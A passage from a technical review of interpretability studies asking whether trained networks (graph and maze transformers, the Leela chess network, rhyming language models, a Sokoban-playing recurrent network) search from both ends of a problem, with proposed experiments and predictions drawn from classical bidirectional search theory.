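A different test would cover those branches too. Researchers could give the network the same graph twice with different goals and compare the early layers. A two-ended search would build different partial paths around each goal. Path merging would build the same sets both times, because they depend only on the edges, and would use the goal only when selecting the answer. The test works on this network because its positions can attend to the whole input. In a network like Brinkmann and colleagues', positions in the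 edge list can't attend to the goal, so those positions would give the same result whatever the method.

### How far a layer can reach

Some transformers can more than double their reach with each layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer that predicts which pairs of vertices are connected. Its input is the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge and, in this version, along the diagonal. An entry of $A^k$ is positive if a path of at most k steps joins the two vertices. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of its stored matrix, so a layer that starts with $A^r$ can produce $A^{3r}$. After L layers, the model can detect paths of up to $3^L$ steps.

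This method finds paths between all pairs of vertices at once. The graphs are undirected, so it also has no forward or backward direction. Ye and colleagues proved that $3^L$ steps is the exact limit for such a network with $L$ layers and non-negative weights. Trained networks with two and three layers were reliable for pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, as the formula predicts, and unreliable beyond that.

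A network tends to learn the matrix method if most of its training graphs are within its reach, but if too many are beyond it, the network tends to learn a shortcut that guesses from the number of edges each vertex has. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random 20-vertex graphs was nearly perfect on similar graphs. It failed almost every time on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, even though no two connected vertices in them were more than nine steps apart. Both kinds of transformer learned the correct algorithm when trained only on graphs within their reach.

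*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that, with suitable weights, a transformer with d layers can solve connectivity on every graph with up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ vertices. By this bound, 40 layers are enough for 1,024 vertices, and every two additional layers double that number.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, combine this kind of growth with depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. Their network writes down each move. Before moving, it checks which unvisited neighbours lead to the goal within a fixed number of steps and takes the first that does. If none does, it continues an ordinary depth-first search. They proved that a transformer with k layers, for k ≥ 3, can look ahead

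$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. One layer stores the edges, the next gathers each vertex's neighbours, each of the following k − 3 layers doubles the radius, and the last chooses the move. Six layers therefore look ahead 9 steps, and ten layers 129.

The moves such a network writes form a search from the start only, while its layers expand the reachable sets around all the edges in parallel. A claim about a transformer's direction of search must therefore specify whether it is about the written moves or the layers.

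The look-ahead check returns only yes or no, so it doesn't guarantee a shortest path. If one neighbour is eight steps from the goal and another is next to it, a six-layer network takes whichever has the lower label. The theorem also doesn't show that training would produce the look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi's training result covers a two-layer network that does plain depth-first search, with one head proposing forward moves and the other proposing backtracking. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar split, in which one head uses the search history to promote backtracking from leaves that aren't the goal.

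### Attending to both ends without searching

A transformer can also use information from both ends of a path without building the path from either end. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths on graphs of up to 10 vertices. In the second layer, some heads attend to edges at the current vertex and others to edges at the target. The researchers found no evidence of any step-by-step search, although this attention pattern could suggest the start of a bidirectional one.

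The network's first layer seems to give every edge coordinates, so that edges close together in the graph have similar coordinates. The network can then choose the edge at its current vertex whose coordinates are closest to those of the edges at the target. These coordinates correlate strongly with those computed from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix describing how its parts connect.

Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that uses the mathematical coordinates in this way. It found shortest paths in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the network. The similar scores show that the method works well enough to explain the network's performance, but any good algorithm would score about as high. The correlation between the coordinates is better evidence that the network uses this method.

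Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that, in two maze-solving transformers, the first layer gathers the information about each connection between squares into one position. Editing a connection there made the network choose a path as if the maze itself had changed. The network therefore relies on this internal map of the maze, but the map isn't evidence of bidirectional search in particular, because a search in any direction would need one.

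### A network whose strategy is known

If any of these methods, such as a probe or a reconstruction, indicates a search from both ends, there is usually no independent way to check the result, because nobody knows in advance which strategy the network uses. A network trained to follow a particular strategy could provide that check.

In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that comes close. A small component called a router selects which layer to run next from a shared library and can use the same layer several times, whereas an ordinary transformer runs its layers in a fixed order.

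They trained a version with 360 million parameters on 7.2 million loop-free 8×8 mazes. For each maze, the training data contained five worked solutions, produced by breadth-first search, depth-first search, A\*, dead-end filling and a bidirectional search that alternates between breadth-first steps from the start and from the goal. Each solution lists the squares in the order the algorithm visits them, followed by the final path. All five use the same format, so only the order of the squares distinguishes the strategies. For instance, when the start and goal are in opposite corners, the bidirectional list jumps back and forth between the two corners.

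During training, only the router received a label specifying the strategy, so the rest of the network got that information only through the choice of layers. The researchers then identified the sequence of layers the router tended to choose for each strategy, removed the label, and forced the network to use that sequence on new mazes. The network produced the intended strategy almost every time.

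This would make a good blind test. One group could force a strategy on a set of mazes and give only the activations to a second group, which would try to identify the strategy. The mazes and the library of layers would stay the same, so a method that reported a two-ended search for all five strategies would clearly be responding to something else. Repeating the test over many mazes would give the method's false-positive and miss rates, which none of the studies of Sokoban networks can estimate.

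The test would cover only searches that a network writes out. A network can write a list that alternates between two ends without building the path that way internally. For example, it might find the whole route by path merging before it writes the first square, then write the list that training requires. Researchers would need a network with known internal steps to calibrate a method that follows plans from tick to tick.

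A DRC trained on mazes could fill that role. Training would require its activations after each tick to match the squares that a hand-written search had reached by then. One copy would learn to match a forward search, another a backward search and a third a search from both ends. If the arrow-timing test proposed for Sokoban could not tell these three copies apart, its result on a network with an unknown strategy would be weak evidence of how that network searches.

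## Chess networks and language models

Researchers also use "forward" and "backward" to describe larger networks not trained to find paths. In the chess network Leela, information about a later move travels "backward in time" to the move the network is about to make. In language models, "backward planning" means choosing words that lead to a rhyme the model has already picked. Both findings show that later steps influence earlier ones, which is a weaker claim than saying that the network searches from both ends.

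### How later moves affect the present one

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. It normally pairs the network with a separate search program, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

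"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's follow-up. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the information it stores at the h4 square should affect whether it plays the knight move.

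To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each board that changed Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's only a little. They then copied the activations at one square, in one layer, from the altered board's run into the original's. At layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55 among squares other than those directly involved in the alteration and the landing squares of the first and third moves.

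One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Zeroing the attention weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the moves a knight, bishop or rook can make. In longer puzzles, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square, which should hide that move's consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

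Finally, a probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. These results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it.

### Passing a result back is not searching from the goal

An ordinary forward search also sends information backward. If a chess program tries a knight move, then a capture, then a rook move that gives checkmate, it passes that result back to the knight move, even though the search began at the current board. A search from the goal would begin with positions in which Black is checkmated and undo moves until it reached the current board. This is feasible only in endings with a few pieces.

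The order in which the moves' squares matter inside Leela doesn't show which kind of search it resembles. The third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square matters most after layer 12. Either kind of search would end by using what it found to choose the first move, just as a forward wave through a maze ends by tracing its route back from the goal. The earlier layers, where the network finds the third move, would be more informative, but Jenner and colleagues don't have a precise account of how it does so. They also note that they tested only one line of play, while search would mean comparing several.

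*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some of that comparison. The study used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela assigned a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. The layer-12 head passed information back within each line, with no sign that it passed information between them. So the network seems to weigh alternatives, but both lines start from the same board and compete, whereas the two halves of a bidirectional search start at opposite ends and meet.

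Cruz also found weaker effects from the fifth move and, near the limit of detection, the seventh. In some puzzles, the layer-12 head appears to carry information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. A search that worked back one move at a time would pass through the third move, so this direct path doesn't look like that kind of search, although other heads could be doing the intermediate steps. Cruz accepts that sophisticated pattern matching could still explain the results.

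In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read out the move that Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer yielded the winning move but the final output did not. The evidence for look-ahead in these puzzles was similar to that in solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker.

Leela's final layers seem to favour safe play over sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to reduce the weight on threats from the opponent, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A two-ended search should abandon a partial plan when it cannot be completed, but Leela seems to abandon sound plans because it favours safety. A change of answer between layers is therefore not enough to show that a network detected a failure and searched again.

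### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, sometimes picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. A model could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

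"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model's computation using 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

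The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", several words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a separate test on 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, a similar edit worked only at the line break.

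This is good evidence that a planned ending can shape the words before it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the features they used missed some plans or because the model doesn't always plan.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes the model as reasoning backwards from "rabbit". In search terms, this is forward search guided by a fixed goal, as in A\*. A backward search would first find a word that could come just before "rabbit", perhaps "starving", then one that could come before that, and so on towards the start of the line. The experiments show "rabbit" influencing "like", but they don't show a chain of words built backwards from "rabbit" to "like".

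### Two measures of planning

Two later studies split rhyme planning into forward and backward planning. In both, "forward planning" means that the model represents a later word and this representation helps produce that word. "Backward planning" means that the same representation shapes the words in between. The terms can mislead readers who know search theory, because "forward planning" here includes choosing the goal, which is where a backward search would start.

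In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) measured each part in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme sound and over 85 with another, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at a single token near the end of a new first line. This required no new features or probes. If the model had stored the rhyme at that token, its second line should end with the new sound. In all but two models, it did so about as often as the model rhymed correctly without the edit. Those two rhymed poorly to begin with.

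For the backward part, the researchers tested whether the words of the second line lead to the rhyme on their own. After a first line ending in "brick", for instance, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to complete the remaining words. All 23 models returned a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance, and lines written under the edit led to the new sound at similar rates.

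Meaning could explain some of this. Lines that rhyme with "night" are often about light and darkness, so the second line may point towards "light" for reasons unrelated to sound. The edit doesn't fully remove this problem, because an average over such lines may reflect their shared subject as well as their rhyme. Repeating the test with rhyme words matched for meaning would help separate the two.

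Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied a stricter standard and found less planning. They studied five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, first using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer, "accountant", needs "an" before it, so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the article. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

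Features for the planned noun were active before the article, even in some models that often chose the wrong article. Setting these features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many errors. Of all the results on language models, this comes closest to backward search, since the goal determines the word just before it, but it covers only one step.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less evidence of backward planning in rhyming couplets, which require a longer plan. When they edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then took second lines written with and without the edit, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so although the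 edit had changed the earlier words in the line, those changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

In most couplets, the larger models seemed to write much of the second line with little planning, then refer back to the first line's ending as they neared the end of the second. A few couplets showed plans for short phrases, such as "in the night".

The two studies cover some of the same models, so their results probably differ because of how they tested them. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the second line's own words as the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and also steered the model, so a rhyme could come from either the first line or the steering and hide a small effect of the second line's earlier words. The results are compatible if the plan slightly shifts the second line's wording towards its rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues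 traced much of the effect to two attention heads that read the end of the first line and mattered mostly late in the second line.

### Where the rhyme is stored

If a model plans its rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, an edit at that token should change the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In the other models, the edit changed the rhyme mainly when applied at the last word of the first line. A model could rhyme with that word by attending back to it when the rhyme is needed, without planning it in advance.

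In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes could read from language models with what the models used. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line.

They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of lines switched to the other rhyme. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of poems. The same edit had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, although the rhyme could also be decoded with probes at the line break in those models. In Gemma, the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads account for about 90%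 of the effect.

The smallest models show no sign of a plan at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line. The added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme stayed the same. Features chosen for their direct effect on the next word might miss a plan stored in another form, so Jacopin also replaced everything the model held at the line break. That changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

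An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), reported that one of these models, Gemma 2 2B, commits to a rhyme word well before its final layers and never corrects it. Adding a contradictory feature in later layers, at up to twice the original strength, did not change the output. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin noted that the effective token was the last one before the rhyme word, not the line break. The result therefore concerns the choice of the next word and provides little evidence about whether a model can revise a plan for a whole line. Jacopin also acknowledges that transformers in general may rarely reverse a strong preference in their later layers.

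### What is missing

A claim of bidirectional search needs two partial plans that both grow, a point where they meet, and some response when they fail to join. The studies above leave these gaps:

| Requirement | Leela | Rhyming language models |
|---|---|---|
| A piece growing from the start | Future moves are present, but their order of growth is unknown | The words already written |
| A piece growing from the goal | Not shown | The rhyme and sometimes a short phrase before it |
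| A meeting point | Not shown | Not shown |
| Revision after a failure to join | Not shown; Leela drops some sound plans | Not tested |

In a language model, the text itself is the forward piece, because it grows from left to right. Whether a hidden piece also grows backward from the end is an open question. Brinkmann and colleagues showed that small transformers can chain backward from a goal on trees, so the architecture allows it. A 14-billion-parameter model showed no long-range planning, but planning increased with size in these studies, so this is weak evidence that much larger models lack it.

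### Looking for a second piece

Gemma-3-27B would be a good model for a first experiment because researchers know that it uses the line break to choose a rhyme. They would train probes at the line break and after each new word to predict each of the last three words of the new line. If the model plans backward from the rhyme, the probes should be able to predict the last two words while the model is still near the start of the line, then the last three, and so on. If the model stores only the rhyme, the probes should be able to predict each earlier word only when the model is close to writing it.

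Stock phrases would be a problem, since anyone who knows that a line ends in "night" might guess that "in the" comes before it. The researchers could compare lines that end in the same word but have different phrases before it, and keep only those in which a probe given the rhyme alone cannot guess the phrase. They would then replace the stored phrase with another that fits the same rhyme. If the model uses the phrase as a target, the words leading up to it should change while the rhyme stays the same.

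To test whether the model revises its plan, researchers could force it to write words that don't fit its planned ending. In the carrot poem, the model might have planned "like a starving rabbit" but be forced to begin the line with "His hunger was a powerful". A planner that revises should lower its activation for "rabbit" and raise it for "habit" before it reaches the end of the line. A model that chooses a rhyme only at the last word would also write "habit", so the timing of the change matters more than the final word. The test also needs a case where the forced words fit the original plan, to show that interruption alone doesn't cause the switch.

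Poems have many acceptable routes, which makes a meeting point hard to identify. A second experiment could use invented towns joined by one-way roads. The prompt would name the start and the destination first, so that later tokens can attend to both, then list the roads in random order and ask the model for the route without written reasoning. The researchers would first find the longest route the model reliably solves, since these models may manage only a few steps without writing out their reasoning.

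Researchers would check each layer, before the model writes its first town, for two facts about every town: whether the start leads to it, and whether it leads to the destination. In a two-ended search, the first fact should spread from the start and the second from the destination, until the model represents both for some town in the middle. Changing only the destination, as in the test proposed for small transformers, would help rule out path merging.

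The researchers could then copy the backward piece from a run with another destination into the layers just before the two pieces meet. If the model uses the backward piece, its first step should change to suit the new destination. To test whether the model can revise its search, they could remove the middle road but leave a longer detour. Both pieces should start to grow as before, fail to join, and then extend along the detour. A model may not have enough layers left to do this in one pass, so the researchers should repeat the test with meaningless filler tokens before the answer, which give the model more computation without letting it write the search down.

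## What search theory predicts about where learned planners fail

The classical theory of bidirectional search gives the conditions under which joining two searches where they meet produces the best path. The Sokoban network seems to search from both ends without satisfying all of those conditions, so the theory should predict some of its mistakes. Researchers have tested a few of these predictions, usually on one or two specially built levels, but the rest are inferences.

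| Classical result | Prediction for the network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The first path to join is the shortest only if each search grows evenly | A longer route wins if it gets a head start | Partly tested, on one level |
| Anything that slows growth on some routes breaks the first-contact rule | A straight route can beat a shorter one with more turns | Untested |
| A search that stores its best path never gets worse with time | Extra thinking time can lead to a worse solution | Seen on individual levels |
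| Frontiers keep growing until they meet | Paths that fade fail to meet on large boards | Tested on two kinds of level |
| Certifying a path requires a lower bound on cost | Thinking time does not depend on how hard the proof would be | Indirect support |
| A state includes every box | Routes that work separately can fail together | Seen on individual levels; a sharper test is possible |

### The first route to join

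When a path connects a box to a target, the network strengthens it and suppresses the alternatives, much as the first-contact rule would. This favours short routes without measuring length. If the box end of every route grows by $v_F$ squares per tick and the target end by $v_B$, a route of L squares joins after

$$\frac{L}{v_F + v_B}$$

ticks, so the shortest route joins first. The two ends can grow at different speeds, as long as each end grows at the same speed along every route.

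In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of their paper on path channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a longer route gets a head start. Their level had two routes from the box to the target, a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They wrote both into the network's starting hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes, kept the 13-square one and erased the other.

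A network that compared lengths would have chosen the 7-square route. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the result to the straight extension kernels, which made the longer route's activation stronger when it reached the target. As a control, they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one. The network then chose the shorter route, so it doesn't simply favour the left side or the longer route. Having one fewer square missing was enough to outweigh the longer route's stronger activation.

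A third version would give the longer route the one-square lead, on a level where its last squares are no straighter than the shorter route's. If the network chooses whichever route joins first, it should choose the longer one there too.

Because the researchers supplied the partial routes, their test shows how the network selects a route but not how often it makes this mistake in normal play, where the partial routes of a 7-square path would join well before those of a 13-square path. Bush and colleagues saw a related mistake under more natural conditions. Their agent kept to its old plan in two of the five levels where they opened a shorter route.

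### Short routes with many turns

In normal play, turns are a likely cause of uneven growth, because the kernels that turn a path are weaker than those that continue it straight. Suppose each square takes one round and each turn adds c rounds. If a route with L squares and k turns grows from both ends, its two halves meet after about (L + ck)/2 rounds. A longer route with fewer turns therefore joins first if it has fewer than c extra squares per turn avoided.

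That preference isn't always a mistake, because turning a box also takes the agent extra moves. After pushing a box right, the agent is to the box's left. To push the box down, it must first walk to the square above the box, which takes at least two moves. A route of L pushes and k turns therefore takes at least L + 2k moves.

A staircase path that goes four squares right and four down, alternating one square at a time, has 8 pushes and 7 turns, so it takes at least 22 moves. A detour that goes up one, right four and down five has 10 pushes but only 2 turns, so it can take as few as 14 moves.

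The network would overvalue straight routes only if c were greater than 2. Researchers could test this by comparing a three-turn route with a two-turn route that is four squares longer, with enough room for the agent to turn the box in two moves. The shorter route would take two fewer moves, but the network should choose the longer one if each turn adds a delay of more than four rounds. Varying the difference in length would give an estimate of c.

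The existing evidence can't show whether learned planners prefer straight routes or good ones. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes an experiment on an almost empty level, where the researchers edited the box plan during the first four moves to impose a winding path. The agent followed that path until the edits stopped, then switched to one with fewer turns, which was also the better path.

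### Moving before the plan is complete

A textbook search returns nothing until it has found a complete path, but the network has to output a move at every step. It may therefore make its early moves before it has found a complete plan.

In another test level from the 2024 paper, the only box is next to its target, and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths. The agent walked three steps along the right-hand path while its planned path was still growing towards the box. Once the planned path reached the box, the agent turned round and took the left-hand path, wasting six moves. When the researchers added either complete path to the network's activations on the first step, the agent followed that path without turning back.

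More thinking time doesn't guarantee a better plan. A program that stores the length of its best path replaces that path only with a shorter one, so its answer can't get worse. The network seems to have no such safeguard. On one medium-difficulty level, it placed box A and then box B when it had no thinking steps. With six, it placed B first and had to walk back to A, so the solution took longer. On another level, the same six steps removed a lot of aimless walking.

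### Paths that fade before they meet

Given enough time and memory, the two frontiers of a textbook search will meet on any finite board where a path exists, because they do not weaken with distance. In the network, each new arrow gets its strength from the one before it, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that paths fade out after 10 to 15 squares. If that limit applies to each end separately, the two ends can join across at most 20 to 30 squares.

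The researchers tested this explanation on the zig-zag levels and on a level where the path growing back from the target hits a dead end and has to backtrack. The unmodified network fails on every zig-zag board larger than 15×15, however long it runs. The network solved the dead-end level on a 20×20 board but not on a 30×30 or 40×40 board.

They then increased the recurrent weights, which carry the hidden state from the layer below and from the previous tick. With these weights multiplied by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. Increasing the weights also let it solve the 40×40 version of the dead-end level, because its paths no longer faded. For that level, the paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4, but the appendix gives a different one and describes the network as unstable at 1.4.

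In this experiment, changing only the recurrent weights fixed the failures on large boards. The replacement output network is therefore an unlikely cause, and the main limit was how far paths could spread. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, where there was little need for stronger weights.

In the invented example of two segments joining on a small board, each arrow on a straight line had 0.8 times the strength of the one before it. Scaling the weights changes that ratio, and the effect builds up with distance, so the factor has to fall within a narrow range.

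| Scaling factor | Ratio per square | Strength after 10 squares | Strength after 20 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 3.11 | 9.65 |

In a real network, the gates cap the activation. If paths get stronger as they spread, many of them could reach the cap, and the network could no longer use differences in strength to choose between them.

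The table also shows how much growing paths from both ends helps keep the signal strong. With the original weights, a path that crosses 20 squares from one end arrives with a strength of 0.01, whereas two paths that meet in the middle have a strength of 0.11.

Researchers could use fading to test for two-ended growth. In a long straight corridor, they could erase the target and measure how far a path spreads from the box, then erase the box and measure how far a path spreads from the target. The longest corridor the network can plan across with both in place should be about the sum of those distances if paths normally grow from both ends, or about one end's distance if they grow only from that end.

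In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong (2026) found that language models solving shortest-path problems also failed as the paths became longer, though they coped well with new maps. Extra computation at test time improved their performance but didn't fix these failures. Tong attributes them to "recursive instability", which need not involve a fading signal like the one in the Sokoban network.

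### Finding a path without proving it is good

The network seems to choose between routes without using U or a lower bound, so it can find a good route but cannot establish that the route is good. The 13-square route was 1.86 times as long as the alternative, so a bounded-suboptimal search that minimised pushes with W = 1.5 could not have accepted it.

Shperberg and colleagues describe how search algorithms differ in balancing finding a path against proving its quality. Greedy best-first search always expands the state with the lowest h-value, which helps it find paths but does nothing to prove them optimal. DVCBS raises the lower bound quickly but often takes longer to find a path. The Sokoban network is closer to the greedy approach, since it was trained to solve levels and got no reward for proving its solutions optimal.

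If the network doesn't prove that its solution is optimal, the difficulty of that proof shouldn't affect its thinking time. The DRC's thinking time did rise with solution length but not with the number of states A\* expanded, many of which only rule out shorter paths. We would expect this from a planner that stops at the first connected path, but many other planners would give the same result.

The researchers have published A\*'s optimal solutions to the Boxoban levels, so comparing them with the network's solutions would show how often and by how much the network falls short of optimal. Sorting the results by number of turns would also test the prediction about turns without any new levels.

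### Learned heuristics in an explicit search

Path activation doesn't estimate cost, so the concepts of admissibility and consistency don't apply to it. They are relevant when a trained network supplies the heuristic for an ordinary search program. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, trained small networks to estimate the remaining cost for A\* in several puzzles.

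Networks trained in the usual way, with equal penalties for high and low estimates, often overestimated. Their estimates were admissible for only 66% of test states in the 8-puzzle and 76% in a 2×2 Rubik's Cube. Sahay lowered the training targets slightly, penalized overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates, and finally subtracted the largest overestimate found on a separate set of states. The corrected heuristic never overestimated on the 8-puzzle test states or on any of the 512 states of a 3×3 Lights Out puzzle.

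The evidence for the cube is weaker because Sahay compared the estimates with the number of random moves used to scramble it, which can exceed the length of the shortest solution. If ten random moves leave a cube eight moves from solved, an estimate of nine passes the check even though it is too high. The final correction relies on the same comparison, so it can be too small, even though Sahay calls it conservative.

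Losing the guarantee doesn't always lead to worse solutions. The ordinary network overestimated for about a third of the 8-puzzle test states, yet A\* still found an optimal path every time. On the cube, its solutions were on average only 0.03% longer than optimal.

Sahay's method does not ensure that the heuristic is consistent. Subtracting the same constant from the estimates for two neighbouring states does not change the difference between them, so if the estimate dropped too much from one state to the next, it still does. In the experiments, however, A\* never had to reopen a state, and Sahay concludes that the heuristics behave consistently in practice.

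The absence of reopened states is only weak evidence that a heuristic is consistent. A\* reopens a state only if it finds a shorter path there after expanding it, and this may not happen even when the heuristic is inconsistent. On the 8-puzzle, A\* expanded about 14 states per search, which left few opportunities for reopening.

Dinh and Dinh (2013), in *Inconsistency and Accuracy of Heuristics with A\* Search*, treat the knapsack problem as a search that starts with all the items and removes them one at a time until the rest fit. Each removal costs the profit of the removed item, so every path to a given set of items has the same total cost, whatever the order of removal. A\* therefore never reopens a state, however inconsistent its heuristic is.

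The distinction matters more for BAE\*, because an inconsistent heuristic can make it return the wrong answer. Suppose the forward search has reached u at a cost of 4, the backward search has reached v at a cost of 4, and an undiscovered edge of cost 1 joins them. The best path costs 9. Now suppose the heuristics give these estimates:

| State | Estimated cost to goal | True cost to goal | Estimated cost from start | True cost from start |
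|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| v | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Every estimate is admissible, but the estimated cost to the goal falls by 5 between u and v, a step that costs only 1. The backward estimate has the same problem. BAE\* gives both u and v a b-value of 13 (for u, 2 × 4 + 5 − 0). If these are the lowest values on the two frontiers, the supposed lower bound is 13. A search that has already found a path of cost 12 would then stop and return it, missing the path of cost 9.

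Researchers testing a learned heuristic for BAE\* should therefore measure its drop across individual moves directly. Dinh and Dinh divide the drop across each move by the move's cost. If this ratio never exceeds some number ω greater than 1, dividing the heuristic by ω makes it consistent. In the example above, that would mean dividing every estimate by 5, which would leave little guidance for the search.

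In many of Dinh and Dinh's knapsack experiments, the more accurate heuristics were also more inconsistent, and A\* expanded fewer states with them. A learned heuristic that helps A\* may therefore be unsuitable for BAE\*.

### Routes that work only separately

Fading paths can't explain all the network's failures, because it failed on most small levels too. The 2024 paper also tested the adapted DRC, without thinking steps, on a collection of published Sokoban levels. It solved 180 of the 482 levels that were no longer than 10 squares in either dimension, 30 of the 203 that exceeded 10 in just one, and 59 of the 480 that exceeded 10 in both.

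The results for individual sets show how poorly size alone predicts success.

| Level set | Levels | Larger than 10 in both dimensions | Solved without thinking steps | Best result with thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 0 | 83.6% | 88.5% |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 19 | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Simple sokoban | 61 | 51 | 54.1% | 60.7% |
| Microcosmos | 40 | 0 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Nabokosmos | 40 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

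The network solved 14 of the 19 large levels in Sokoban Jr. 1 but none of the Nabokosmos levels. It generally did best on the sets that people find easier. Running the network with scaled weights on the same sets would help separate the causes of failure. If fading is the problem on the larger Simple sokoban levels, the network should solve more of them with scaled weights, while its results on Nabokosmos should barely change.

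One possible cause of the failures on small levels is that the network plans each box's route separately, so two complete routes may not combine into a legal solution. In the level below, P is the agent, A and B are boxes, and each T is a target.

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  #  #  .  .  #  #  #
#  #  #  .  .  #  #  #
#  T  .  A  B  .  T  #
#  #  #  P  .  #  #  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

Boxes A and B each have a straight two-push route to a target, A to the left and B to the right. But the agent has to stand where B is to push A left, and where A is to push B right, so it can't start either route.

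The level does have a solution. The agent walks under B and pushes it up one square, which puts the agent immediately to the right of A. It pushes A left onto its target, walks round to the square above B, and pushes B back down. It can then stand in A's original square and push B right onto the other target.

This takes six pushes instead of four. The two extra pushes move B up and then back to where it started, so a search for the shortest route for B alone would leave them out, whether it ran from the box, the target or both.

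Search theory predicts that the network will draw both straight routes and join each to its target, but have no legal way to carry out either plan. The agent may then walk back and forth, or push a box up twice, leaving the box stuck against the top wall. As a control, the researchers could move B one square to the right so that the agent can stand between the boxes and carry out both routes. They should also test other arrangements, because two-box levels differ from the four-box levels used in training.

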